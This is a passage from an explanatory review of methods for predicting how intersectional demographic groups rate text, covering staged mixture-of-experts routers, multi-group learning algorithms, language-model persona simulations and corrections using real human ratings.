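| Model | Tokens with a changed set of experts | Stereotyped sentence preferred, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 99.7% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
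| Qwen3 | 99.4% | 60.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen1.5 | 60.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral | 17.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% |

In OLMoE and Qwen3, almost every token went to a different set of experts in the adjusted layers, yet the preference for stereotypes changed by less than a percentage point. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For the fifth model, DeepSeekMoE, no adjustment strength improved the score, so the method did not change it. Picking experts at random or adding noise to the router produced changes of similar size. The four adjusted models' writing also showed no consistent improvement.

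Lee and colleagues chose which layers to adjust, and how strongly, using some of the same sentence pairs they later tested on. This would normally make a method look better than it is, so the lack of an effect is more convincing. But they adjusted only a few layers, and the rest of the network may have carried the same associations, so their results don't prove that experts play no role in stereotyping.

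DEM-MoE differs from these models because its training ties routing directly to people's ratings, so its experts may have more influence on its output. But the study by Lee and colleagues shows that a chart of expert use is weak evidence, because an expert may respond to the word "female" without much affecting the model's output about women. They also used only one demographic word per prompt and left combinations for later work. A similar experiment could switch off expert 1 in DEM-MoE and test whether predictions worsen more for women with little schooling than the separate losses for women and for people with little schooling would suggest.

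## What would routing in stages add, and has it been tested?

A staged router would first choose a broad branch of experts, such as those for Black raters, and then an expert for a narrower group within that branch, such as Black women. Xu and colleagues suggested this for DEM-MoE, and Sun and colleagues suggested it for CuMA, but neither team built it. The closest method with published results is MGL-Tree, which gives a subgroup its own predictor only when the data justify it. It did well on large census datasets, but it arranges groups in a tree, so Black women can inherit from Black raters or from women, but not from both.

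### Two choices multiplied together

Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, describe staged routing in language models as a product of two probabilities. For an input *x*, the probability of using expert *e* in branch *g* is

$$p(e \mid x) = p(g \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, g)$$

In a demographic model, *x* would be the comment and a description of the rater. If the branch for Black raters has a probability of 0.8, and the expert for Black women has a probability of 0.75 within that branch, the expert's overall probability is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

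The formula changes nothing by itself, because it also describes a flat router. In the earlier example, four experts have weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If we group the first two into a branch, the branch has a weight of 0.83 and the first expert has 0.73 of that. Multiplying the two gives 0.61, the first expert's original weight.

A staged router behaves differently from a flat one only if its designer restricts it, for example by making it commit to one branch. Suppose the two experts in branch A have probabilities of 0.30 each, and those in branch B have 0.35 and 0.05. A flat router that uses one expert picks the one at 0.35. A staged router that must commit to one branch picks branch A, because its total is 0.60 and branch B's is 0.40, so it can't use the expert at 0.35.

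Xu and colleagues describe their idea only as "routing first by demographic category, then by intersectional identity". They don't specify whether the first stage would choose an attribute, such as race, or one of its values, such as Black. They warn that explicit structure won't guarantee fair representation of intersectional identities while there is so little data from minoritised groups. A staged router therefore needs a rule for combinations with too few people.

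### One rater's route

Suppose a developer branches by race, then gender, then age, and always uses the expert for the narrowest group with at least 30 people. The data include 300 Black raters, of whom 40 are women and 6 are women aged 18 to 27. To predict how a 24-year-old Black woman will rate a comment, the router goes from the branch for Black raters to the one for Black women and stops there, because the next group is too small. Black women average 3.7 in the original invented ratings, so a well-trained expert predicts about 3.7 for her.

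If only 20 of the 300 were women, the router would fall back to the expert for all Black raters. Their average is 2.95, because most of them are men, who average 2.9. The prediction for the women would be 0.75 too low. The 20 women's own average would typically be off by only 0.2, given the spread between people used earlier (0.9 points). Partial pooling avoids this abrupt switch at 30 people, since the weight it gives to a cell's own data grows smoothly with the number of people in the cell.

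### How MGL-Tree chooses

Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, replaced the fixed minimum with a comparison of errors. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train one predictor on everyone and another on each group's own data.
2. Give everyone the general predictor to begin with.
3. Go down the tree one level at a time. For each group *g*, measure how often the predictor inherited from its parent is wrong about the group's training data, and how often the group's own predictor is wrong.
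4. Switch to the group's own predictor if it wins by at least a margin $\epsilon(g)$. Otherwise keep the inherited one.

In symbols, with $L_S(f \mid g)$ for the error of predictor *f* on the training data from *g*, the group switches if

$$L_S(f^{\text{parent}} \mid g) - L_S(\hat{h}^{g} \mid g) \ge \epsilon(g)$$

The margin depends on the number of people in the group, $n_g$, the number of groups $|G|$ and the number of candidate predictors $|H|$:

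$$\epsilon(g) = 18\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|G||H|) + \ln(8/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

Deng and Hsu proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's true error on every group is within 2ε(*g*) of the lowest error any candidate predictor could achieve for that group.

The constants in the margin are far too conservative to use directly. With 54 groups, 1,000 candidate predictors and δ = 0.05, a group needs about 8,700 members before the margin drops below 1, the largest possible difference between two error rates. The experiments evidently used a smaller margin, because in the Californian employment data the tree gave separate predictors to Native women under 35 and to those aged 35 to 59, although the data contain only 3,531 Native people.

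The bound is more informative about how the margin scales. Quadrupling the number of people halves the margin, while multiplying the number of groups by 100 raises it by only 16% in this example. Training a separate predictor for every cell scales much worse. If a broad group consists of 36 equal cells, each predictor trains on 1/36 of the data, and the error bound for the broad group is about six times as large.

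A switch lower in the tree can't raise a parent group's training error. Suppose a predictor is wrong for 40% of Black women and 20% of Black men, and the two groups are the same size, so its error for Black raters is 30%. If a new predictor cuts the error for Black women to 25%, the error for Black raters falls to 22.5%, and predictions for everyone else stay the same.

### What happened on census data

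Deng and Hsu tested the method on 12 datasets from the US census. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job or has public health coverage. Nine datasets each covered one state (New York, California or Florida), and three combined 18 states. In the single-state datasets, one of the hierarchies split people by race, then sex, then age, which gave 36 cells at the bottom of the tree.

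The researchers compared MGL-Tree with a predictor trained on everyone, with separate predictors for each group, and with *Prepend*, an earlier method that accepts overlapping groups. Prepend builds a list of rules that each pair a group with a predictor. Whenever a different predictor would improve results for some group by a set margin, Prepend adds a rule for that group at the top of the list. Each person's prediction comes from the first rule that applies to them.

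On test data, MGL-Tree consistently matched or beat the first two approaches and did at least as well as Prepend for almost all groups. The table shows how many of California's 36 cells ended up with each predictor when every predictor was a logistic regression.

| Predictor used for the cell | Employment, MGL-Tree | Employment, Prepend | Income, MGL-Tree | Income, Prepend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
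| Its own | 26 | 36 | 10 | 28 |
| The one for its race and sex | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The one for its race | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The one for everyone | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

When predicting income, MGL-Tree used far fewer cell-specific predictors than Prepend and was more accurate for many groups. Deng and Hsu think Prepend overfitted the small cells. This result is the best evidence that a fallback rule is worth having, and it counts against giving every combination its own expert.

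Size alone didn't determine which cells fell back to the general predictor. In the income data, all six cells for the 8,656 Black people kept it, while three of the six cells for the 7,410 people of two or more races got their own predictors. The general predictor may have suited Black Californians well, or its errors may have been too small to pass the margin.

Some of the gains may have nothing to do with intersections. Employment rises and then falls with age, and a logistic regression with only a linear age term can't fit that curve, so splitting people into age bands would help even if no attributes interacted. Simple predictors did gain the most from the tree, while random forests and other flexible models, which can learn curves and interactions on their own, gained little.

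The data also covered many more people than most rating datasets do. The state datasets had between about 71,000 and 376,000 people, compared with 17,172 annotators for the toxicity ratings. The outcomes were facts about each person rather than their judgments of a text.

### Black women get one parent

MGL-Tree requires any two groups to be either nested or disjoint. "Women" and "Black raters" are neither, so the developer has to split by race first, which makes Black raters the parent of Black women, or by gender first, which makes women the parent.

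Falling back to one parent group loses the information from the other, even if the attributes don't interact. In the additive version of the invented ratings (3.5 for Black women, 3.1 for Black men, 2.9 for white women and 2.5 for white men), a Black woman who falls back to the average for women gets 3.2, the same as in a model that uses only gender. If she falls back to the average for Black raters, she gets 3.3.

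An expert for Black raters that also receives the rater's gender can recover some of the loss, but it has to learn the gender gap from Black raters alone. If the data include 10 Black women, 290 Black men and 300 white raters of each gender, the gap estimated from Black raters has a standard error of 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for the gap estimated from white raters. An additive model uses both groups. A strict tree estimates the gap separately in every branch, and its estimates are least precise in the branches with the fewest women. Falling back to a general predictor that receives every attribute can therefore be better than stopping at the parent. This may be one reason the general predictor was good enough for so many of the census cells.

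Deng and Hsu report similar findings for every order of the attributes and suggest that a domain expert could choose one. This is reassuring when cells have thousands of members, because they rarely fall back to a parent group. In a rating dataset with one or two people per combination, nearly every cell would fall back, and the order of the attributes would determine which group it fell back to.

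The developer can't simply add the second parent to the tree, because a switch could then harm a group the algorithm had already dealt with. In the earlier example, the error fell to 25% for Black women and 22.5% for Black raters. The algorithm might next consider all women, nine in ten of whom are white, and test a new predictor that cuts the error for white women from 30% to 20% but raises it for Black women from 25% to 45%. The error for all women falls from 29.5% to 22.5%, so the algorithm accepts the switch. But the error for Black raters rises to 32.5%, higher than before either change.

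### Methods that accept overlapping groups

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalised the general problem, now called multi-group learning, of finding a single predictor that does almost as well on every group as the best candidate predictor for that group, even if different groups need different ones. This is easy when the groups are disjoint, because each can use its own best predictor, but when groups intersect, one person may belong to two groups whose best predictors disagree. Rothblum and Yona note that the guarantee depends on which groups and candidate predictors the developer lists, and that someone who wanted to discriminate could leave a group out.

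Later algorithms differ in how much data they need and in what they produce:

| Method | Overlapping groups | Data needed to halve a group's error bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGL-Tree | No | 4 times as much | A fixed tree |
| Prepend | Yes | 8 times as much | A fixed list of rules |
| Sleeping experts | Yes | 4 times as much | A random choice among predictors |

Prepend's bound also depends on the size of the smallest group in the collection, so adding a tiny cell weakens the guarantee for everyone.

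The sleeping-experts method, which Tosh and Hsu applied to this problem in 2022, comes closest to a router with several parents. As Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, each expert pairs a candidate predictor with a group and is awake only for members of that group. For a Black woman, the experts for everyone, for women, for Black raters and for Black women are all awake. The algorithm goes through the training data one example at a time and shifts weight towards the awake experts that predict well. For a new person, it averages the awake experts' weights across all those steps, then draws a predictor at random according to the averaged weights.

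Sun, Chzhen and colleagues also proved that the error bound can shrink much faster, in proportion to the group's size instead of its square root, if one predictor is clearly the best for the group. For Black raters, that predictor must be better than the others by a clear gap in every cell they belong to, not just on average. The faster rate is therefore least likely where attributes interact strongly enough to change which predictor is best.

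Deng and Hsu doubted that the sleeping-experts method was practical, because it has to keep a weight for every candidate predictor. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) removes that obstacle in theory with an algorithm that reaches the best possible rate for overlapping groups. The algorithm repeatedly calls a procedure that finds the best pair of a group and a predictor, and this joint search can be intractable even when searching for each separately is easy. The final predictor is still randomised unless the inputs can be put in a fixed order. The general guarantee is also weak for small groups, because the data needed for a group with a share γ of the population grows with 1/γ², which is 10,000 for a group of 1%.

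Intersectional groups are an easier case. With six attributes, a person belongs to only 2⁶ = 64 groups, one for each subset of the attributes. Okoroafor showed that when each person belongs to a limited number of groups and a program can list them, an ordinary training procedure for the predictors is enough, and the data needed grow only with 1/γ, which is 100 for the same group. Overlap therefore reduces accuracy for simple methods such as Prepend, but no longer for the best known ones. For a cell of three people, all of these bounds allow too much error to be useful.

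A neural router could also combine several parents, but averaging their predictions can give the wrong answer. In the additive ratings, the expert for Black raters predicts 3.3 and the expert for women predicts 3.2, so any weighted average lies between 3.2 and 3.3, below the true 3.5 for Black women. Adding each group's distance from the overall mean of 3.0 gives 3.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.5. Experts trained separately should therefore return corrections for the model to add up. Experts trained together can learn larger corrections to make up for the averaging. A further, penalised correction for Black women would turn this design into the penalised sum described earlier, with both parents combined as the fallback.

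### Staged routers in language models

Engineers who build large language models have tested staged routing much more thoroughly, although their routers sort words or image patches instead of people. Molodtsov and colleagues built Hi-MoE, which divides 64 experts into four groups and always uses two from each. They compared it with OLMoE-7B, which picks any eight of the 64, after training both on about 58 billion tokens. Hi-MoE's average perplexity over 11 kinds of text was 5.6% lower, and its experts' workloads varied 40% less.

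Routing in stages reduces the choice of experts. An unrestricted router can pick eight of 64 experts in 4.4 billion ways, while taking two from each of four groups leaves 207 million. Taking all eight from one group, as a strict demographic branch would, leaves 51,480. Molodtsov and colleagues also warn that groups with similar inputs may end up learning the same things, so they added a term that rewards decisive routing. In a smaller model, this term improved perplexity more than the term that balances the groups.

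Hi-MoE's success isn't evidence that choosing a branch helps, because Hi-MoE never has to choose one. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (Kladny, Mordig and colleagues, 2026) tested a router that does restrict each token to the experts in selected groups. This router had the worst perplexity of four methods in seven of eight comparisons. On one medium-sized model, its perplexity was 25.7, compared with 22.8 for an ordinary router with fewer, larger experts.

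Kladny and colleagues' own method, AIR-MoE, also works in two stages and had the best perplexity in all eight comparisons. It matches a token to a shortlist of experts, then scores only those experts. Unlike the groups in the strict hierarchy, the shortlists can overlap, so a widely useful expert can appear on many of them. They suspect that the lack of overlap explains the hierarchy's poor results, though the two methods also differ in other ways. If they are right, an expert on Black women's ratings should be reachable from both a branch for Black raters and a branch for women.

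Two of the reasons for staging in language models don't apply to demographic models. AIR-MoE saves computation by not scoring up to a million experts for every token, but DEM-MoE seems to have only about six, and scoring even one expert for each of the 2,523 combinations in the toxicity data would take little computation. Balanced workloads keep computer chips busy, but demographic groups differ in size. If 10% of raters are Black and 90% are white, and a penalty forces the Black and white branches to handle equal numbers, 80% of the raters in the Black branch will be white.

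### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether staging helps, a researcher could train the following models on the same ratings, with the same text encoder and about the same number of trainable parameters:

- an additive model, in which attributes can interact with the text but not with one another
- a flat router, which receives all the attributes at once
- a joint model, which adds a penalised correction for each combination to the sum of the attributes' effects
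- a staged router with a fallback rule, in one version for each order of the attributes and another with several parents
- a staged router that assigns raters to branches at random, with the same branch sizes

The random version is a control. If it did as well as the demographic one, the benefit would come from having branches at all.

The test raters shouldn't appear in the training data, since a model can otherwise do well by memorising individuals. The researcher should also compare predicted and actual averages for each cell, because an error in a cell's average has little effect on the error for individual ratings. In the original ratings, predicting 3.5 for Black women instead of 3.7 raises the typical (root-mean-square) error on an individual rating only from 0.90 to 0.92.

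Rare cells have too few people for such a comparison, but a researcher can simulate a rare cell by leaving most of a common cell's raters out of the training data. If a cell has several hundred raters, the researcher could include 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 of them in training and test on the rest. Repeating this for every large cell would show how many people from a cell each design needs before it beats the additive model. The method would still miss anything peculiar to groups that are rare in reality.

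The table's results with no training raters show what each design would predict for Black women if the model perfectly fitted training data from only the other three cells. In this case, the staged routers fall back to their parent's average.

| Design | Original ratings (true average 3.7) | Additive ratings (true average 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Joint, with penalised corrections | 2.9 | 3.5 |
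| Staged, race first | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Staged, gender first | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Flat router | Depends on training | Depends on training |

None of the first four designs can learn an interaction in people missing from its training data. Withholding a whole cell therefore tests whether a model keeps the additive information, while the cells with 30 or 100 training raters test whether it learns anything more. CuMA's test on held-out profiles covered only the first question.

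The test needs more raters when the interactions are smaller. Suppose the joint model has learned every interaction exactly, each test rater gives one rating, and ratings within a cell vary by 0.9 points as before. If the interactions are 0.2 points in size, about 640 test raters give an 80% chance of telling the joint model from the additive one. DIVE has 637 raters in total, so none would be left for training. If the interactions are only 0.05 points, the test needs about 10,000 raters, which would leave roughly 7,000 of the toxicity dataset's annotators for training.

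## Can language models stand in for the people who are missing?

Language models can give rough estimates for broad groups and extra training data for some rating tasks, but so far they are poor substitutes for people with rare combinations of attributes. If a survey contains only thirty Black Republicans, a developer can cheaply prompt a model to answer as a Black Republican a thousand times and use the answers to fill the cell. But the developer can already calculate an additive prediction for that cell from real people's answers, so the simulated answers are useful only if they are more accurate than that prediction.

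### Synthetic ratings for DEM-MoE

Xu and colleagues tried this with the five datasets they used for DEM-MoE. They gave four open language models an item and a description of an annotator, and asked for a short explanation from that person's point of view, followed by a rating. LLaMA-3.3-70B did best. The table compares its average error with that of a baseline that always predicts the dataset's mean rating. The last column shows whether adding synthetic ratings to DEM-MoE's training data helped.

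| Dataset | Error, always the mean | Error, LLaMA personas | Correlation with human ratings | Effect on DEM-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.47 | Helped |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 0.829 | 0.488 | 0.20 | Helped |
| Toxicity | 1.045 | 0.927 | 0.41 | Not discussed |
| Politeness | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.50 | Little or none |
| Doctor-patient conversations | 0.873 | 1.015 | 0.23 | None |

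Across the four models and five datasets, persona ratings beat always predicting the mean in only 4 of 20 cases, and three of those were with LLaMA. The mean is a lenient baseline, since the median is the constant prediction with the lowest average absolute error.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the correlations that the persona ratings match human ratings moderately well. But a model that used only the comment's text, without the persona description, would also agree with people about which comments are worse. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the persona ratings with ratings from the same models without a persona, so we can't tell how much the descriptions contributed. Errors were mostly no larger for minority groups than for majority groups, but they checked only one attribute at a time.

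For the training experiment, the researchers drew personas only from the combinations of attributes already present in each dataset, so the synthetic ratings could add to combinations with few ratings but not supply missing combinations. Three schemes picked personas at random. One added half as many synthetic ratings as an item had real ones, another added the same number, and the third added enough to bring every item up to the dataset's maximum. A fourth scheme clustered annotators by demographics and rating habits. To create disagreement, it took half of an item's synthetic annotators from the core of one cluster and half from the most distant clusters.

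DEM-MoE then learned from the synthetic ratings first and the real ones afterwards, from both together with equal weight, or from both together with each synthetic rating weighted by

$$w_i = A_i \cdot \frac{1}{T_i} \cdot \frac{1}{P_i}$$

Here $A_i$ is high when the language model has been accurate for the demographic groups the persona belongs to. $T_i$ is based on the model's error for a cluster of similar annotators, such as young Black women with a high-school education, and $P_i$ is how common that cluster is. Real ratings have a weight of 1. If $A_i$ and $T_i$ are both 1 and the cluster contains 5% of annotators, the weight is 20. Unless the researchers rescaled the weights, one synthetic rating from a rare group would then count as much as 20 real ones. That would be hard to reconcile with their advice to minimise the influence of synthetic data and never to use it in place of human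 judgments.

No method helped on every dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that synthetic ratings are useful where raters disagree, but not where ratings depend on personal experience, such as with doctors. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because annotator agreement was equally low for offensiveness and the doctor-patient conversations (α = 0.29). In the table, synthetic ratings helped on the two datasets where LLaMA's personas beat the mean and did little on the other two. This may be a simpler explanation, but with only four datasets, the pattern could be a coincidence.

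On the two datasets that benefited, randomly chosen personas helped more than clustered ones. The gain may therefore come from having more ratings per item, regardless of whom the personas are supposed to represent. Xu and colleagues averaged the errors over demographic categories, so their results don't show whether predictions improved for rare combinations of those categories.

### Two attributes in the prompt, one in the answer

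Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether a model uses both attributes when a prompt mentions two. They asked eight language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to distribute 1,000 imaginary members of a group across the answers to each Pew question. They compared the results with the real group's answers.

The models' errors showed which attributes they had used. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a model's percentages are off by +10, 0 and −10 points for Black respondents and by 0, +10 and −10 for Republicans. In real groups, the effects of two attributes on people's answers nearly add up, so a model that also adds them should be off by about +10, +10 and −20 for Black Republicans. If it answers as though the prompt mentioned only race, it will be off by +10, 0 and −10.

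For each pair of attributes, the researchers checked whether the model's error was closer in direction to the sum of the two single-attribute errors or to the better-matching one of the two. The single-attribute error was closer in 75.3% to 81.2% of cases, depending on the model.

Like the similar test on real people's answers, this one favours the single attribute, so the researchers had to calibrate it. They built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's own errors, with noise taken from repeated runs of the same prompts. When the artificial errors were exact sums, one attribute still matched better 40.3% of the time. When the errors came from one attribute only, it matched better 84.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's real figure was 78.4%, which is most of the way to the second case:

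$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} = 0.87$$

With each model's own noise, this index was between 0.83 and 0.95 for all eight models. The sum counts a model's error for the whole population twice, because that error is part of its error for every group. Correcting for this gave a range of 0.80 to 0.95. The second attribute may still have had some effect, since a mix of the two weighted heavily toward one would produce similar results.

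With three attributes, the full sum matched best in only 7.8% to 10.0% of cases. The figure would have been 67.2% if GPT-4o-mini had combined all three attributes, and 6.6% if it had used only one.

The attribute that survived was the stronger influence on real people's answers in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. In the five models with full data, race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence warranted, and religion 5 points less often, while gender survived 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini mostly dropped minority identities. It under-used "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian", "atheist" and "Jewish" by 19 to 23 points, and over-used "white" by 16.

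One possible remedy is to tell the model to combine both attributes. This instruction changed GPT-4o-mini's figure from 79.4% to 79.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 79.7% to 83.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning resulted in 79.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 85.5% for Haiku.

The researchers don't know what happens inside the models, but their other tests make a simple misunderstanding of the task unlikely. The pattern persisted when models simulated one respondent at a time, and when the researchers read the probability of each answer before the model wrote anything. Reversing the order of the attributes usually didn't change which one the answers reflected. Two open models neglected race and religion even before they were trained to follow instructions. The pattern may therefore come from how the models learned to associate groups with opinions, and adding a sentence to the prompt does little to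 change those associations.

GPT-4o-mini was already wrong about the single groups, so combining the attributes properly wouldn't have made its answers accurate. On average, 23.8% of its simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match real people with the same pair of attributes. Adding up the model's own single-attribute shifts instead gave an error of 24.7%, while adding up the real shifts from the survey gave 6.2%. The 6.2% makes addition look slightly more accurate than it is, because everyone in a pair also belongs to both single groups, but the split-sample check described earlier supports the same conclusion.

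We can express these errors as the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. On a question with four equally popular answers, a random sample of 20 people typically misses the true distribution by about 15%. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini's answers are about as accurate as a sample of 8 real respondents, or about 15 after allowing for noise in the survey itself. GPT-5.5's error was 34% to 38% lower on the two survey waves used to test it, which would make it equivalent to very roughly 20 to 55 respondents. Many rare cells contain fewer respondents than that. But GPT-5.5 collapsed pairs to one attribute as often as GPT-4o-mini did, and anyone with the survey can do better by adding up the real shifts.

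### How many attributes to mention

Individual ratings show a similar limit. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and emotion. The researchers tried every combination of attributes in each dataset and scored most tasks by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human ratings and 0 for chance-level agreement.

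Describing the annotator helped most on toxicity. Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 0.276 without a description to 0.323 with one that included LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Four of the five models did best with one to three attributes, and the fifth did best with none. On politeness, four models did best without any description. Adding race lowered one model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and another's from 0.244 to 0.101.

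The full set of attributes was never the best choice, but the comparison favours smaller sets. With eight attributes, there are 56 ways to choose three and only one way to choose all eight, so there are 56 chances for a three-attribute prompt to score well by luck. The number of combinations doesn't explain why longer prompts did worse in general, because there are also 56 ways to choose five.

Across 25 pairings of model and task, the researchers found no significant correlation between how much an attribute influenced human ratings and how well a model did when the prompt mentioned that attribute. A developer therefore can't simply prompt with the attributes that most influence people's ratings. The researchers tested no large models, which may respond differently.

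### Where simulations do better

Some recent results are more encouraging, mainly because the task is easier. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts how whole countries answer survey questions. The method always uses age and gender, and for each question a language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity to add. The method then lists the combinations of these attributes, writes a persona for each and generates several different viewpoints per persona. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each viewpoint, and the method averages these distributions.

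On 28,763 country-question pairs, this brought predictions 13% to 25% closer to the real distributions than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities' texts. The researchers also compared their simulated subgroups with real respondents from two international surveys, and found that generating several viewpoints per group instead of one reduced the average subgroup error from 0.381 to 0.267, where zero is a perfect match.

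These results are compatible with the collapse to one attribute. Errors for different groups can cancel out in a national average. The subgroup check shows that variety within a group helps, but it doesn't show whether the model used every attribute in the description. Wu and colleagues also didn't report a comparison with an additive estimate from real single-attribute groups. On the full set of questions, using one viewpoint per group hurt the results more than removing the demographic descriptions.

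The method also isn't designed to count rare groups correctly. It estimates the size of a combination by multiplying the shares of its attributes, as if the attributes were independent. Suppose half of a country is Muslim, and half belongs to an ethnic group whose members are all Muslim. Multiplying would put Muslims outside that group at 25% of the population, when there are none. A language model then removes combinations rated implausible, and Wu and colleagues warn that this can exclude real minorities. The best results came from weighting every remaining group equally, regardless of size.

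Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models to estimate a group's view instead of playing one of its members. A typical question was what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, they compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 people from the relevant group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

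The model has an advantage here because a single person's yes or no is a very noisy estimate of a percentage. If a share *f* of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of *k* members' answers has a mean squared error of *f*(1 − *f*)/*k*. A model with bias μ and variance *V* does better when

$$\mu^2 + V < \frac{f(1-f)}{k}$$

When *k* is small, a language model doesn't have to be very accurate to do as well as asking *k* people. For a comment that divides a group evenly, the average of three to five people is typically off by 22 to 29 percentage points. Asking more people reduces this error, but asking the same model again doesn't remove its bias.

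Amin and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's error on DICES grew with each attribute added to the definition of a group. They attribute this to thin or stereotyped training data, but part of it may be noise in the human averages, since DICES has only 2.6 raters per full combination of attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found larger raw errors for unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, but the difference disappeared once they allowed for sample size. Amin and colleagues do have other evidence that models are limited. People were better than most models at estimating which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse, apparently because the model began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object.

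### Correcting the model with a few real people

A safer method uses real ratings to correct the model's. Suppose a model rates 1,000 comments on behalf of people over 50 and gives an average of 2.4. On the comments that real people over 50 have also rated, their ratings are on average 0.5 lower than the model's. The corrected estimate is 1.9.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested such corrections on offensiveness and politeness. With GPT-5.2 and 200 human ratings, the average errors for three age groups, in percentage points, were:

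| Method | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Persona | 19.7 | 7.0 |
| A few human-rated examples in the prompt | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Corrected, human ratings chosen at random | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Corrected, more ratings where the model does badly | 6.0 | 7.1 |

Personas made almost no difference on offensiveness, while the corrections removed most of the error. All the methods did about equally well on politeness. Choosing whom to ask based on the model's expected errors gave worse results on average but slightly better ones for people over 50, the hardest group to predict.

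Mehrotra and colleagues left combinations of attributes for later work because they would need more human ratings. The correction can't do much for a tiny cell. If the model's ratings correlate at 0.5 with those of the cell's members, an ideal correction makes three human ratings about as informative as four. The correction protects against a biased model, but most of the information still has to come from people.

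### Making new examples from parent groups

A developer can also create training data for a small cell without asking a language model to imitate anyone. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, did this for classifiers of texts and photographs. In their hate speech data, African American men under 45 have three parent groups, each defined by two of the three attributes. To create an example for the smaller group, the method takes the embedding of one example from each parent, all with the same label, and mixes them:

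$$x_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, x_{\text{parent } i}$$

Training sets the weights λ so that the new examples resemble both the real members of the small group and its parents. A second version learns a weight for each number in the embedding instead of one for each parent.

The false positive rate for the worst-treated group fell from 46% to 36% on hate speech, with no loss of overall accuracy. On texts about anxiety, it fell from 51% to 35%, but accuracy averaged over the two classes dropped from 63% to 60%.

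Maheshwari and colleagues then replaced the parents with groups that had no members in common with the target, and the results were almost as good. For hate speech, using the real parents had lowered a measure of unfairness from 0.46 to 0.27, and using the unrelated groups lowered it to 0.29. The real parents gained a clearer advantage only on a set of celebrity photographs, as the number of attributes grew. Most of the benefit in the text data therefore probably came from more varied training examples, not from information about the small group. The attributes here also describe the people in the data, whereas a rating model has to predict how a group judges what it reads. Mixing labelled examples can't supply a judgment that nobody in the parent groups has made.

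### Uses the evidence allows

A report shouldn't present simulated answers as the views of a rare group. Where a survey covers the broad groups, adding together the shifts it measured for each one gives a better estimate, and partial pooling can add information from the rare group's few respondents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend judging simulations against multilevel regression and poststratification, a standard version of this method that also weights the estimates by each group's share of the population.

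When no ratings exist, a model's estimate for a broad group can serve as a first guess, about as informative as ratings from a handful of people. Asking the model for the group's percentage is better than asking it to play a member of the group. Researchers can use the guess to decide which items or groups to study, as long as they then collect real ratings.

Synthetic ratings are also legitimate as extra training data if they improve predictions for real people whom the model hasn't seen. The test should cover combined groups as well as single-attribute ones.

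A developer could also add the language model's estimate to a partial pooling model as another predictor. Its weight would depend on how much it improves on the additive prediction in cells with many people, and would be zero if it doesn't help. This still assumes that the language model is as reliable for rare groups as for common ones, which a developer could confirm only with data from more people in the rare groups.

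## When does modelling an identity turn into essentialising it?

A demographic model essentialises an identity when it treats a group's average as something every member shares, or as the reason members judge as they do. Calculating the average does neither. Groups often differ on average, but membership usually predicts an individual's judgements only weakly, and ratings alone can't establish that membership explains those judgements.

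### Essences, stereotypes and explanations

The psychological idea goes back to *Psychological essentialism* (Medin and Ortony, 1989), which described an essence as a placeholder, because people can believe that a category has one without knowing what it is. Someone may be sure that women share a deep nature without being able to describe it. *childhood essentialism* (2025) adds that people think of this essence as internal and causally powerful, and that essentialism differs from stereotyping. Believing that nurses are kind is a stereotype, but few people think that being a nurse is anyone's inner nature.

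In research published in 2000, Nick Haslam and colleagues found two strands in essentialist beliefs. One is that a category is natural and fixed, and the other is that its members are alike, so knowing someone's group tells you a lot about them. A rating model involves no assumption that categories are natural, but it can easily treat their members as alike by predicting the same answer for everyone in a cell.

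In *What's wrong with essentialism?*, the political theorist Anne Phillips (2010) distinguishes four meanings of essentialism. The first is attributing a trait to everyone in a category. The second is attributing a trait to the category itself, as though the trait were natural when society may have produced it. The third is speaking of a group as a single political actor, and the fourth is policing membership, so that people without the expected traits don't count as real members. A dataset owner would do something like the fourth by discarding a rater as careless because her answers differ from those of other Black women.

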